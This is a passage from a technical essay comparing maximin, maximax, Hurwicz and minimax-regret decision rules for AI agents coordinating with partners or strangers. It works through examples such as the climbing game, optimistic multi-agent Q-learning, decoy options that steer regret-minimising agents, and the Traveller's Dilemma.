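Suppose the friend's agent has access to a shared travel account and might cancel every booking, which would leave the user with −5 whatever the user's agent does. This adds a column of −5s to the trip table, so every act now has a security level of −5. Maximin therefore ranks them all equally and no longer recommends working alone. This is the triviality problem, in which maximin stops distinguishing between acts because of a state where they all do equally badly.

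This violates Maskin's requirement that states in which all acts are equally good should not affect the choice. Insufficient reason satisfies it because the new column adds the same amount to every total. Minimax regret also satisfies it because every act has zero regret in that column. Lexicographic maximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs, and again chooses working alone. But this repair works only if the tie is exact. If sharing the work let the agent save one small deposit, raising its payoff in the new state to −4.9, both versions of maximin would choose sharing because of that 0.1 difference.

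Evidence may also never affect what a maximin agent does. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recalls that Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", and notes that an agent using it to choose between treatments ignores the results of randomised trials. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result for a policy maker deciding whether to replace the status quo. In their model, the data are noisy and may not settle whether the new policy is better, even in large samples. Any plan that adopts the policy after some results has a chance of adopting it when it is harmful. Always keeping the status quo avoids that risk, so maximin recommends it whatever the data show. Admissibility does not help to choose a better plan, because every plan in this class of problems is admissible.

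Maximin may also prevent an agent from learning to trust a stranger by trying it out on small tasks. If the columns of the decision table are the stranger's whole policies, one of them may be to do good work on every small task and then sabotage the first large one. No record of good work on small tasks rules this out, so a maximin agent may never trust the stranger with a large task. Evidence can affect the decision if the agent instead applies maximin to a limited set of probability distributions over those policies.

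Puppe and Schlag's result on outcome spaces suggests another way to deal with the column of −5s. Milnor's axioms single out maximin only if the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in one state is lower than every payoff in the other states, maximin compares acts only by their payoffs in that state, but a rule that ignores that state and applies maximin to the rest satisfies the same axioms.

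If cancellation always leaves the user worse off than any other state could, an agent can therefore accept Milnor's axioms, ignore cancellation and work alone as before. This is sensible when nothing the agent does affects how bad the cancellation is. But the axioms would also allow it to ignore a disaster that one of its acts could largely prevent, which is when a designer would want maximin. Whether an agent should ignore a bad state depends on how much it can do about that state, and the axioms do not take this into account.

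### Whose worst case counts

Maximin guarantees a minimum only for the deciding agent's own payoff. Tennenholtz points out that an agent can follow the rule without knowing anything about the other side's payoffs. This is convenient when dealing with strangers, but it also means the agent can follow maximin perfectly without considering how its actions affect anyone else.

Suppose one of the drivers in Chicken has an armoured truck and loses only 0.5 in a collision, while the other driver still loses 10. The truck driver's worst payoff is −1 from swerving and −0.5 from driving straight. Under maximin, the truck driver therefore drives straight, whatever happens to the other driver, because the rule still guards only against the worst outcome for the agent using it.

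One remedy is to add the other driver's payoff to the truck's. A collision then counts as −10.5 and every other outcome as 0, so a truck using maximin swerves. But when payoffs are added, one party's gains can offset another's harm. If getting across first were worth 15 to the truck's owner even after a collision, the collision would count as 5, and the truck would drive straight again.

Setting a separate minimum payoff for each affected party avoids this. The designer could exclude any act that might leave another driver with less than −1, and let the truck choose among the remaining acts by its own payoff. Driving straight would then be ruled out however much the owner stood to gain. To set these minimums, the designer must identify who might be harmed and estimate how badly, because maximin doesn't provide that information.

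## Maximax and the Hurwicz rule in shared tasks

Maximin suits a counterpart that would gain by hurting the agent. In some tasks, however, both agents receive the same payoff, as when two robots either carry a table upstairs together or drop it. Such a partner has an incentive to help the agent reach its best payoff, so maximax is more reasonable here than it is against nature.

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows how caution can lower the agents' payoffs in a shared task. Each agent picks a, b or c without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the payoff in the table.

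| Agent's act | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best joint plan is for both agents to play a. Insufficient reason selects c, which has the highest average payoff. Maximin also selects c, because c never yields less than 0, and so does minimax regret, because the largest regret is 11 for c, 37 for a and 41 for b. The same is true for the partner, so two agents that follow any of these three rules both play c and receive 5, while two maximax agents both play a and receive 11.

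An act's best payoff is what the pair receives if the partner makes the best reply to it. If the partner sees the agent's choice before moving, it will make that reply, so every act will yield its best payoff. If both move at once and one cell of the payoff table is better than all the others, the agents can reach that cell by each choosing the act with the highest best payoff.

This reasoning works only if the partner also aims for the best cell. Against a partner that cautiously plays c, playing a yields 0 and playing c yields 5. If the partner plays a with probability p and otherwise picks b or c equally often, a is the agent's best act only when p is above about 61%.

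### Learning that forgives a partner's mistakes

Agents often have to learn the payoffs by trial and error while their partners are still exploring too. A partner that explores at random makes action *a* look terrible, even though *a* is half of the best plan. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this problem "relative overgeneralization" and describes how the agents' exploration causes a drift towards joint policies that are robust but not the best.

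The remedy that Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed is to ignore disappointments. The agent doesn't observe its partner's actions. It keeps one estimate for each of its own actions a in each position x, starting from the lowest possible reward. After a reward r and a move to position x′, it updates the estimate:

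Q(x, a) ← the larger of Q(x, a) and r + γ × [the largest Q(x′, a′) over all actions a′]

Once act a has yielded 11, a later reward of −30 does not lower its estimate. The agent thus learns each act's best payoff and applies maximax to these values. When rewards and state transitions involve no chance, this method provably finds an optimal joint policy.

Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme because it uses one learning rate to raise estimates and a smaller one to lower them. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method is ordinary Q-learning when the two rates are equal, and it becomes Lauer and Riedmiller's method as the rate for raising estimates approaches 1 and the rate for lowering them approaches 0.

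Let ρ be the lower learning rate divided by the higher one. When both rates are small, an estimate settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. In the climbing game, against a partner that plays all three acts equally often, the estimate is (11 − 30ρ)/(1 + 2ρ) for a, as long as this is positive, and 5/(1 + 2ρ) for c. The agent is therefore optimistic enough to prefer a to c only if ρ is below 1/5.

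Lenient learning reduces the agent's optimism over time. At first the agent ignores low rewards because it assumes its partner is still exploring. It ignores fewer of them each time it repeats an action in the same state, and eventually it learns each action's average reward. This schedule suits partners that learn alongside the agent. It doesn't suit a partner that someone else built and that has stopped learning, because exploration can't explain that partner's early failures.

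*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat) compares several methods on three versions of the climbing game. In the second version, when both agents play b, the payoff is 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of 7. In the third, every payoff is random. The table gives the share of 500 runs in which the agents found the best joint plan.

| Method | Fixed payoffs | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
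|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lauer and Riedmiller's method | 100% | 7% | Not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Matignon and colleagues' recursive FMQ sets the degree of optimism by how often an act has earned its best reward. It scores each act as F × best + (1 − F) × average, where best and average are the act's best and average rewards so far and F is the frequency of the best reward. An act that has rarely earned its best reward therefore scores close to its average. The method works only for games with a single position.

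More recent work applies optimism to neural networks. Many training methods make an action more or less likely according to its "advantage", which measures how much better or worse than expected it turned out. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replace negative advantages with zero, so a bad result does not directly make an action less likely. Their method outperformed strong alternatives on 13 of 19 cooperative tasks and matched them on the rest. When they instead kept a fraction of each negative advantage, smaller fractions worked better. They left random rewards for later study.

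Optimism is harder to combine with deep Q-learning, which already tends to overestimate action values. Zhao and colleagues found that optimistic updates can make this worse. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that earlier optimistic strategies fall short in tasks where coordination mistakes strongly distort what the agents learn.

### Learning with a partner whose actions are visible

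The "friend" half of Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning is also optimistic, but the agent observes its partner's actions. Like minimax-Q, it keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions. To value a new position, it takes the highest estimate over both agents' actions:

V(x′) = the largest Q(x′, a, o) over all a and o

With this information, the agent can tell bad luck from a partner's mistake. In the version of the climbing game with one random payoff, it learns that the pair averages 7 when both play b and 11 when both play a, so it chooses a. Lauer and Riedmiller's method instead values b at 14, the highest reward b has produced.

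Tracking every combination of actions requires a much larger table, and the agent must also see what its partners do. Matignon and colleagues give an example with seven agents that have six actions each. An agent that tracks only its own actions needs six estimates per position, or 42 for the whole group, while one that tracks every combination needs 6⁷, or 279,936.

Friend-Q never uses its observations to judge whether its partner is a friend. In the trip example, the friend's agent could obstruct the joint plan a hundred times, with a payoff of 0 each time, and Friend-Q would still choose the plan because it is worth 4 if the friend's agent joins. Friend-Q would keep wrongly predicting that the friend's agent will join, even though its payoff estimates were accurate.

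### Where optimism fails

Random payoffs mislead an optimistic agent because it treats every bad result as someone's mistake. Hysteretic learning reduces the error but cannot always remove it. If both agents play b in the version with one random payoff, the estimate for b settles at 14/(1 + ρ). This falls below 11, the payoff when both play a, only if ρ is above 3/11 (about 0.27). But against a partner that explores uniformly, the agent prefers a to c only if ρ is below 0.2, so no fixed ratio meets both conditions. Hysteretic learning still succeeded in 82% of runs, probably because the agents explored less as training went on and so needed less forgiveness.

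Optimism can also cause accidents. Matignon and colleagues had two predators learn to catch a prey on a grid, with a reward of 10 for a capture and a penalty of 50 if the predators collided or one attacked without support. A fifth of moves did not go as intended. In the last 1,000 test trials, predators using Lauer and Riedmiller's fully optimistic method received 6,109 penalties, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic learning and 2,325 for ordinary Q-learning. The optimistic predators made about 25 captures per trial and the hysteretic predators about 40, while ordinary Q-learning made the fewest. The optimistic predators did not learn to avoid collisions because their method ignored penalties.

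Agents that cannot see one another's actions can still learn to reach the team's optimum when chance affects outcomes. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* presents formal guarantees of this, which it tentatively describes as the first. The guarantees require every agent to follow the prescribed learning procedure, and an agent cannot assume that a stranger will.

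Maximax can also fail when several joint plans are equally good. In the penalty game, also from Claus and Boutilier, both agents receive 10 if both play a or both play c, but −100 if one plays a and the other c. They receive 2 if both play b, and 0 if only one does. Maximax ranks a and c equally. If each agent breaks the tie by flipping its own coin, they miscoordinate half the time and average −45.

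Lauer and Riedmiller solve this by having each agent change its current action only when it finds a better one. The first time both agents happen to play a, they get 10 and adopt a. When they later try c together, they get 10 again, so they stay with a. This convention requires a shared history, which agents meeting for the first time don't have.

A central planner could tell both agents which plan to follow. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that treating a game with a common payoff as one planner's problem preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which optimal plan each agent will choose. A single message such as "I'll play a" would solve the penalty game if the other agent believed it.

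The third difficulty is that a partner may have other aims and prefer a different outcome. Such a partner can exploit an optimistic agent by making a very good outcome possible and then preventing it. Suppose a seller offers a contract that pays the agent 50 if the seller approves a refund and 0 if not, while a rival offers a guaranteed 4. A maximax agent signs the first contract even if the seller never approves refunds. An agent using the Hurwicz rule with α at only 0.1 also signs it, because the contract scores 0.1 × 50 = 5. For any α above zero, the agent will choose the seller's contract if the promised payoff is large enough.

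Optimism is safest when the designer can verify that the agents share a payoff, chance has little effect on the outcome, and one joint plan is clearly best. An agent's claim that it wants the same outcome is weak evidence of a shared payoff, because an agent with other aims would say the same.

### Who sets the optimism weight

Under the Hurwicz rule, a scores 41α − 30 in the climbing game and c scores 5α, so the agent plays a only if α is above 5/6. The partner's payoffs are slightly different, so its threshold is 6/7. In the trip example, an α of 1/4 was enough for the agent to risk the joint plan. An agent with α at 1/2 would therefore risk the joint plan in the trip example but choose the safer c in the climbing game, where a failed plan can give a payoff of −30.

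A high α is better understood as a belief that the partner will usually adapt to whichever act the agent chooses. A designer cannot simply set α to the chance that the partner will cooperate, because α is not the probability of any one state. If the designer has evidence about how often partners play a, it is better to assign that probability to the column for a and calculate each act's average payoff.

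Milnor's axioms allow every α from 0 to 1, but Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, argues that only 1/2 is rational. He applies the Hurwicz rule to probabilities, giving weight α to the highest probability of winning that the agent's information allows and weight 1 − α to the lowest. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and an agent wins a prize worth 1 if the coin that counts lands heads. The first coin counts if the counterpart refuses to help, and the second counts if it helps. The chance of winning is 1/2 either way, so Binmore requires this gamble to be exactly as good as the toss of a single fair coin.

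The agent is certain to win if both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, and can win only if at least one does, which has probability 3/4. The gamble's score is therefore

(1 − α) × 1/4 + α × 3/4 = 1/4 + α/2,

which equals 1/2 only if α is 1/2. (Binmore's formula gives wider limits, 0 and 1, but they have the same midpoint.)

Binmore's argument depends on the order of the calculation. An agent can instead average over the coins separately for each state, as Maskin and Nehama do with mixed acts. The gamble's expected payoff is then 1/2 whether the counterpart helps or refuses, so its Hurwicz score is 1/2 for every α. The argument therefore constrains an agent that starts from upper and lower probabilities, but not one that applies the Hurwicz rule to a payoff table in the usual way.

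Binmore also notes that the values of an event and its opposite always sum to 1 only if α is 1/2. A very optimistic agent can therefore accept a certain loss. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the counterpart helps and another pays 1 if it refuses. With α at 0.75, an agent that judges each ticket separately values each at 0.75. It would buy both at 0.7 each, spending 1.4 for a certain return of 1. An agent that considered its purchases together would avoid this loss, but an assistant that handles thousands of small transactions may not consider them together.

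Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, no longer prefers equal weights. He finds a weighted geometric mean of the upper and lower probabilities more attractive, partly because it builds in an aversion to unknown odds. If the agent knows nothing about the counterpart, the lower probability that the counterpart helps is 0. Any geometric mean that gives the lower probability some weight is then also 0, so the agent would value the first ticket at nothing, as a maximin agent would.

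A designer could instead infer α from how users choose. People in experiments often prefer known odds, which corresponds to an α below 1/2. But Binmore reports very little aversion to unknown odds in experiments he ran with others, and suggests the crucial factor was that the experimenter had little room to manipulate the draw. If so, a low α may partly reflect distrust of whoever controls the outcome, and a value measured with strangers would be too cautious for trusted partners. Players may also have strategic reasons to pick a particular α, as in Lee and Walrand's games, where players choose how optimistic to be.

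None of these grounds supports using one value of α for every task. With equal weights, both agents would play c in the climbing game and lose the benefit that made optimism attractive there. A designer who uses the Hurwicz rule should set α separately for each kind of partner and task, and test it on cases with known answers.

### Refusing to hedge

Because the Hurwicz rule violates convexity, it can rank an even mixture of two equally good acts below both. Suppose exactly one of two strangers will do a job worth 1, and the agent doesn't know which. Giving the whole job to one stranger yields (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on which stranger the agent chooses, and giving half to each yields (0.5, 0.5). With α at 0.75, giving the whole job to either stranger scores 0.75 and the even split scores 0.5. The agent therefore gives the whole job to one stranger, and would do so even if it could have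 a certain 0.7 instead.

Lowering α to 1/2 removes the problem only when there are two states. If exactly one of three strangers will do the job, an agent with any α above zero prefers giving the whole job to one stranger over splitting it between two.

Commitment can help a partner coordinate. In the penalty game, a partner who sees the agent settle on a can match it, but can't reliably match an agent that keeps tossing a coin between a and c. This is a reason to commit only when the partner can see the choice and wants to match it. The Hurwicz rule also makes the agent refuse to hedge in the case of the two strangers, where nobody benefits from its commitment.

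### Payoffs between the best and the worst

Shared tasks often end in partial success, with a partner that does half its share or finishes late. The Hurwicz rule uses only an act's best and worst payoffs, so the quality of outcomes in between doesn't affect its ranking. Acts with payoffs of (0, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 4) tie for every α, although the second is better in the middle state and no worse elsewhere. The number of good states doesn't matter either. With a hundred possible kinds of partner, an act that yields 4 with 99 of them and 0 with one ties with an act that yields 4 with one and 0 with 99.

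One reply, in a reader's comment on *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, is that an agent without probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases. That may explain why nobody can derive a particular weight, but it does not justify a tie between (0, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 4), since an agent can prefer the second without using any weights.

Richard Pettigrew's generalised Hurwicz rule, from *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, gives a weight to every payoff according to its rank. If an act's payoffs from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, its score is

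w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. Maximin puts all the weight on the worst payoff and maximax puts it all on the best. The ordinary Hurwicz rule divides it between those two, and insufficient reason spreads it equally.

In the trip example, an agent that weights the payoffs 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, from worst to best, scores sharing the work with checks at 1.1, working alone at 1, and both versions of the joint plan at 0.8. An ordinary Hurwicz agent that also gave the best payoff a weight of 0.2 would work alone, because it would put the remaining 0.8 on the worst payoff.

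Pettigrew's method for deriving the weights also suggests how to elicit them. A designer could ask a user what guaranteed payoff is as good as an act that pays 1 in one unknown state out of four and 0 in the others. The answer is the weight on the best payoff. The same question with two paying states gives the sum of the weights on the two best payoffs, and so on. A user with the weights above would answer 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

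The rule cannot take account of middle payoffs without violating column duplication. Suppose an act pays 0 if the counterpart refuses and 3 if it helps. With a weight of 0.4 on the better payoff, the act scores 1.2. Splitting the refusal into two identical states gives (0, 0, 3), which still scores 1.2 only if the best of the three payoffs has a weight of 0.4. Splitting the help instead gives (0, 3, 3), which scores 1.2 only if the weights on the middle and best payoffs sum to 0.4. The middle weight must therefore be zero, which restores the ordinary Hurwicz rule. Gustafsson's theorem extends the conflict to every rule that satisfies admissibility and the other conditions.

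The axioms in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* need one correction. The summation axiom requires that if a ~ b and a′ ~ b′, then a + a′ ~ b + b′, where adding two acts means adding their payoffs in each state. By symmetry, (1, 0) ~ (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to both sides gives (2, 0) ~ (1, 1), which holds only if the better and worse payoffs have equal weight. The axioms as stated therefore allow only the principle of insufficient reason. Pettigrew's proof adds only acts whose payoffs rise in the same order across the states, so restricting the axiom to such acts preserves the proof and allows unequal weights.

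The generalised rule can also satisfy convexity, provided that no payoff gets more weight than a worse one. The weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 meet this condition. But the condition limits how optimistic the agent can be. In the climbing game, the weight on the best of the three payoffs could be at most 1/3, and the agent would never play a.

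## Minimax regret and the influence of available options

Minimax regret needs neither an optimism weight nor weights on the states. It compares each act with the others available, which limits how far the agent can fall short of the best choice. But the comparison also means that an option the agent doesn't choose can change its decision.

### A bound on avoidable losses

If an act's largest regret is 2, its payoff is within 2 of the best available in every state, as Halpern and Pass explain in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008). Its expected payoff is also within 2 of the best act's, whatever the probabilities of the states, because an average of gaps that are each at most 2 is at most 2. In the trip example, suppose the user thinks the friend's agent will probably join and the friend doubts it. The fallback's largest regret is 1, so its expected payoff is within 1 of the best act's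 under either person's probabilities. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2021), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, consider such compromises valuable when someone has to justify a decision to people who see the situation differently. The bound applies only to the states the agent has listed.

Regret also excludes losses the agent cannot avoid. If the friend's agent might cancel every booking, the agent still picks the fallback, even when sharing the work would save the small deposit that changed the choice under both versions of maximin. The deposit gives the other acts a regret of only 0.1 in that state, which is too small to change the agent's choice.

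The rule can also recommend a cautious trial of a stranger. Suppose an agent has 30 identical tasks, each worth 1 if the agent does it alone. A delegated task is worth 3 if the counterpart helps and 0 if it refuses, and the counterpart will either help with all the tasks or refuse them all. Doing everything alone has a regret of 60 if the counterpart would have helped, and delegating everything has a regret of 30 if it refuses. Delegating 20 tasks and keeping 10 limits the regret to 20 in both cases, whereas a maximin agent would delegate nothing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* derives the general formula for dividing patients between two treatments. Applied here, the formula sets the delegated share at the possible gain per task divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss, or 2/(2 + 1).

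### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

Suppose the user's agent in the trip example finds a discounted package that the friend's agent must book exactly as instructed. A passive counterpart would do that, for a payoff of 5. A counterpart that joins the plan would adjust the bookings and lose the discount, and the package also fails in the other two states. The package's payoffs are therefore (5, 0, 0, 0). The best payoff against a passive counterpart rises from 2 to 5, which adds 3 to the regret of every old act in that state.

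| Act | Passive | Joins the plan | Obstructs | Own project | Largest regret | Before the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the work with checks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| Work alone | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Stake everything on the joint plan | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Joint plan with a fallback | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **1** |
| Discounted package | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | – |

The agent now shares the work with checks instead of choosing the fallback, although it doesn't buy the package and has learned nothing about the counterpart. This switch violates row adjunction, the axiom that adding an act must not change the ranking of the existing acts.

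The agent keeps the fallback if the package's payoff is below 3, shares the work if it is between 3 and 6, and buys the package if it is above 6. Minimax regret satisfies special row adjunction, so an unchosen option can change the decision only if it is better than every other option in at least one state.

Allowing mixed acts changes the result, but it still depends on the available options. The agent would then buy the package with probability 5/9 and otherwise stake everything, which limits its largest regret to about 2.2. It would never share the work, although before the package was available it could have used a coin toss that chose sharing half the time.

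### Steering an agent with decoys

A decoy is an option that someone adds to influence the choice among the others. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example that shows why decoys matter for safety. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one cupcake or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container to check.

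| Act | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret | With the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | **4,999** | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

At first the robot checks. Halpern and Leung then add an option that doubles the gains and losses of continuing. The robot doesn't take the new option, but it now continues with the delivery instead of checking.

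Suppose the client knows that ten cupcakes are broken and collects a penalty when a delivery fails. The client can get the robot to deliver without checking by offering to double the contract, which costs the robot's owner 5,001 more than checking would have. The client never has to honour the offer, because the robot doesn't accept it. Decoys are therefore cheaper than the side payments that can steer a maximin agent, since an honest platform would sometimes have to make those payments.

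The method works in many payoff tables. A counterpart that wants the agent to choose a certain act looks for a state in which that act is the best existing option. It then offers a new option that is even better in that state but carries a penalty in other states, so that the agent won't accept it. If the offer is good enough, that state determines the largest regret of every existing act, and the agent picks the act that does best there. In the original trip example, a luxury plan with a payoff of 6 if the friend's agent joins and −3 otherwise would make the agent stake everything. An obstructive counterpart could describe such a plan without risk, since the high payoff occurs only in a state that isn't the true one.

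One safeguard is to calculate regret from a fixed reference set of acts, such as those available before the counterpart made any offers:

Regret(a, s) = the largest u(b, s) over all acts b in the reference set − u(a, s)

The agent can still accept a new offer, which will have negative regret in any state where it beats every reference act, but the offer no longer changes the regret of other acts. With the four original acts as the reference set, neither the discounted package nor the luxury plan would displace the fallback. This rule satisfies row adjunction for offers outside the reference set, and column linearity as long as a change to a state's payoffs also applies to the reference acts. It violates the part of symmetry that requires treating all acts alike, because it measures regret only against the reference acts. The designer also has to keep counterparts from influencing the reference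 set.

### Independence as a reason to accept the violation

Proponents of minimax regret can reply that maximin has a comparable defect, because it violates von Neumann–Morgenstern independence. This axiom requires the ranking of acts to stay the same when the agent mixes every act with the same further act, using the same known odds. Stoye (2011) characterised the main rules in a single framework and found that this axiom selects minimax regret over maximin.

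In the earlier choice, delegating a task yields 0 if the counterpart stays away and 3 if it gets involved, while working alone yields 1 either way, so a maximin agent works alone. Now suppose there is an even chance that the platform's own staff will take over, whatever the agent decides, and that their work is worth 4 if the counterpart stays away and 0 if it gets involved. Delegating then has an expected payoff of 2 if the counterpart stays away and 1.5 if it gets involved, while working alone has 2.5 and 0.5, so the maximin agent delegates. Yet its decision matters only when the staff don't take over, and in that case the payoffs are the same as before.

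A minimax regret agent delegates in both cases. Mixing adds the same amount to every act in a column, which doesn't affect regret, and multiplies each regret by the probability that the agent's decision matters. The largest regrets fall from 1 and 2 to 0.5 and 1, so their order stays the same.

Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms shows the same trade-off. Minimax regret satisfies independence but depends on the menu, and maximin does the reverse. An agent that maximises its expected payoff under a single probability distribution satisfies both axioms. For such an agent, minimising expected regret leads to the same choice, because the average of the best payoffs is the same for every act. Unchosen options therefore matter only to an agent that lacks such a distribution. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye uses this as a behavioural test, identifying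 ambiguity with dependence on irrelevant alternatives.

Stoye's result shows what an agent gains by accepting menu dependence, but decoys can still harm the agent. It can reasonably prefer independence if its counterparts can't alter its menu, but when it negotiates with strangers, they usually can.

### Whether other menus matter

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, rejects the objection altogether. He argues that an agent wants to do well in the choice it actually faces, and that what it would have chosen from another menu does not affect how well it does. He calls this "respect for actuality". The only rule he considers compelling for everyone under ignorance is never to choose a weakly dominated act (admissibility). Minimax regret respects actuality because it uses only payoffs in the table the agent faces, although it has to combine payoffs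 from different acts to find the best payoff in each state.

Dominitz and Manski still defend this position in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026). They aim to improve decisions in practice, whereas axiomatic theory, as they describe it, treats consistency across hypothetical choices "as a virtue per se".

Manski also answers Herman Chernoff's 1954 objection that the presence of an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. He points out that Chernoff offered only an intuition and never argued that minimax regret has bad consequences for the person deciding.

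This is a good reply when the unknown element is nature. In Manski's example of a farmer choosing a crop, the weather doesn't choose the farmer's menu. But the client in the cupcake example can choose the robot's menu, so the second menu is no longer hypothetical, and the extra loss of 5,001 is the kind of consequence Manski found missing from Chernoff's argument. The robot could treat the client's offer as evidence that something is wrong, but it would then need some view of who makes such offers and why, which minimax regret doesn't supply.

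The menu of options can also change during a decision. Manski accepts that an agent facing a series of choices should consider the later ones. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) examine an agent that adopts a plan for responding to data before seeing the data. They use an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, who told some Saudi men how many other men support women working outside the home. All the men then chose between signing their wives up for a job-matching service and taking a cash bonus. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up, compared with 1 of the 16 others.

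The minimax regret plan nevertheless recommends withholding the information from this subgroup. The plan in effect scores each option by its number of successes minus half its number of trials. Informing the men scores 7 − 15 = −8, and not informing them scores 1 − 8 = −7. Informing them scores lower because more men were in the informed group and fewer than half of them succeeded. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups in which the plan withheld the information although a conventional test favoured giving it.

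Their remedy is to apply minimax regret after the data arrive, over the effects that are still plausible. In this experiment, that means giving the information whenever the estimated effect is positive. An agent that tests a stranger on small tasks should likewise apply the rule after it sees the results. If it commits to a plan before the tests, it may have no reason to follow that plan afterward.

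### Regret when the other players also choose

To calculate its regret in a game, a player needs some assumption about how the others behave. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, assume that a player knows what each type of opponent would do but has no probabilities for the types. The player's regret against a type is the difference between the best payoff it could get against that type's strategy and the payoff it actually gets. In a minimax-regret equilibrium, each player uses a strategy that minimises its largest regret over the others' possible types, given the others' strategies.

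For example, suppose the friend's agent can process only booking format A or only format B. A successful booking is worth 4 in format A, which includes a discount, and 2 in format B. Always sending A has a largest regret of 2, which occurs if the agent can process only B. Sending A with probability 2/3 lowers the largest regret to 4/3. The expected payoff is then 8/3 instead of 4 if the agent can process only A, and 2/3 instead of 2 if it can process only B. These strategies form an equilibrium because each type of agent uses the only format it can. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every game with finitely many players, actions and types has a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

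Schlag and Zapechelnyuk extend a similar idea to games with several moves. In their "perfect compromise equilibrium", a player minimises its largest loss at each decision, over all the beliefs it still considers possible. They apply it to two firms that compete on price and know only upper and lower limits on each other's costs. The firms would shut down under maximin, but under the compromise rule they stay in business and earn close to what they could if they knew each other's costs.

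In both models, the players know one another's strategies, which an agent can't expect when it meets a stranger. According to Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, Linhart and Radner went to the other extreme in 1989 and treated the other player's behaviour as a move of nature, as the trip example does. *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty* (Renou and Schlag, 2010) falls between these approaches, since its players may be unsure whether the others are rational and what the others expect. When sellers in this model set prices, their best policy is to choose a price at random from a range, which fits the spread of prices observed in experiments and real markets.

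### The Traveller's Dilemma

Halpern and Pass instead apply minimax regret repeatedly, starting with no assumption about the other player. Their main example is the Traveller's Dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each traveller asks for a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If they ask for the same amount, both receive it. Otherwise, the traveller who asked for less receives that amount plus a reward p, and the other receives the lower amount minus p.

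Suppose p is 2. If both ask for 100, either could get 101 by asking for 99 instead. The other could then undercut that with 98, and so on down to 2. Asking for 2 is the only Nash equilibrium. A maximin agent also asks for 2, because any higher request could yield 0.

To calculate regret, suppose the other traveller asks for k. The best reply to any k above 2 is k − 1, which yields k + 1. A traveller who asks for m has the following regret:

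- If k is above m, the traveller gets m + 2, so the regret is k − m − 1. It is largest when k is 100, at 99 − m.
- If k equals m, the regret is 1.
- If k is below m, the traveller gets k − 2, so the regret is 3.

Requests from 96 to 100 therefore have a largest regret of 3. A request of 95 has a largest regret of 4, and lower requests have even larger ones. In the second round, both travellers consider only requests from 96 to 100. The regrets are now as follows, with the other traveller's request at the top.

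| Request | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 remains. Two travellers who reason this way receive 97 each instead of 2, although either could have got 98 by asking for 96.

The prediction fits an experiment, described by Halpern and Pass, in which Becker, Carter and Naeve asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies for the game with p equal to 2. Of the 45 who named a single amount, 33 asked for at least 95 and only three asked for 2. A request of 97 did best against all the submissions, averaging $85.09, and a request of 2 did worst, averaging $3.92. Halpern and Pass also explain why larger values of p lead to lower requests. The surviving request is 101 − 2p for p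 up to 49, and 2 for p of 50 or more. Players in experiments by Capra and colleagues likewise asked for high amounts when p was low and moved towards 2 when it was high, although the equilibrium is 2 in both cases.

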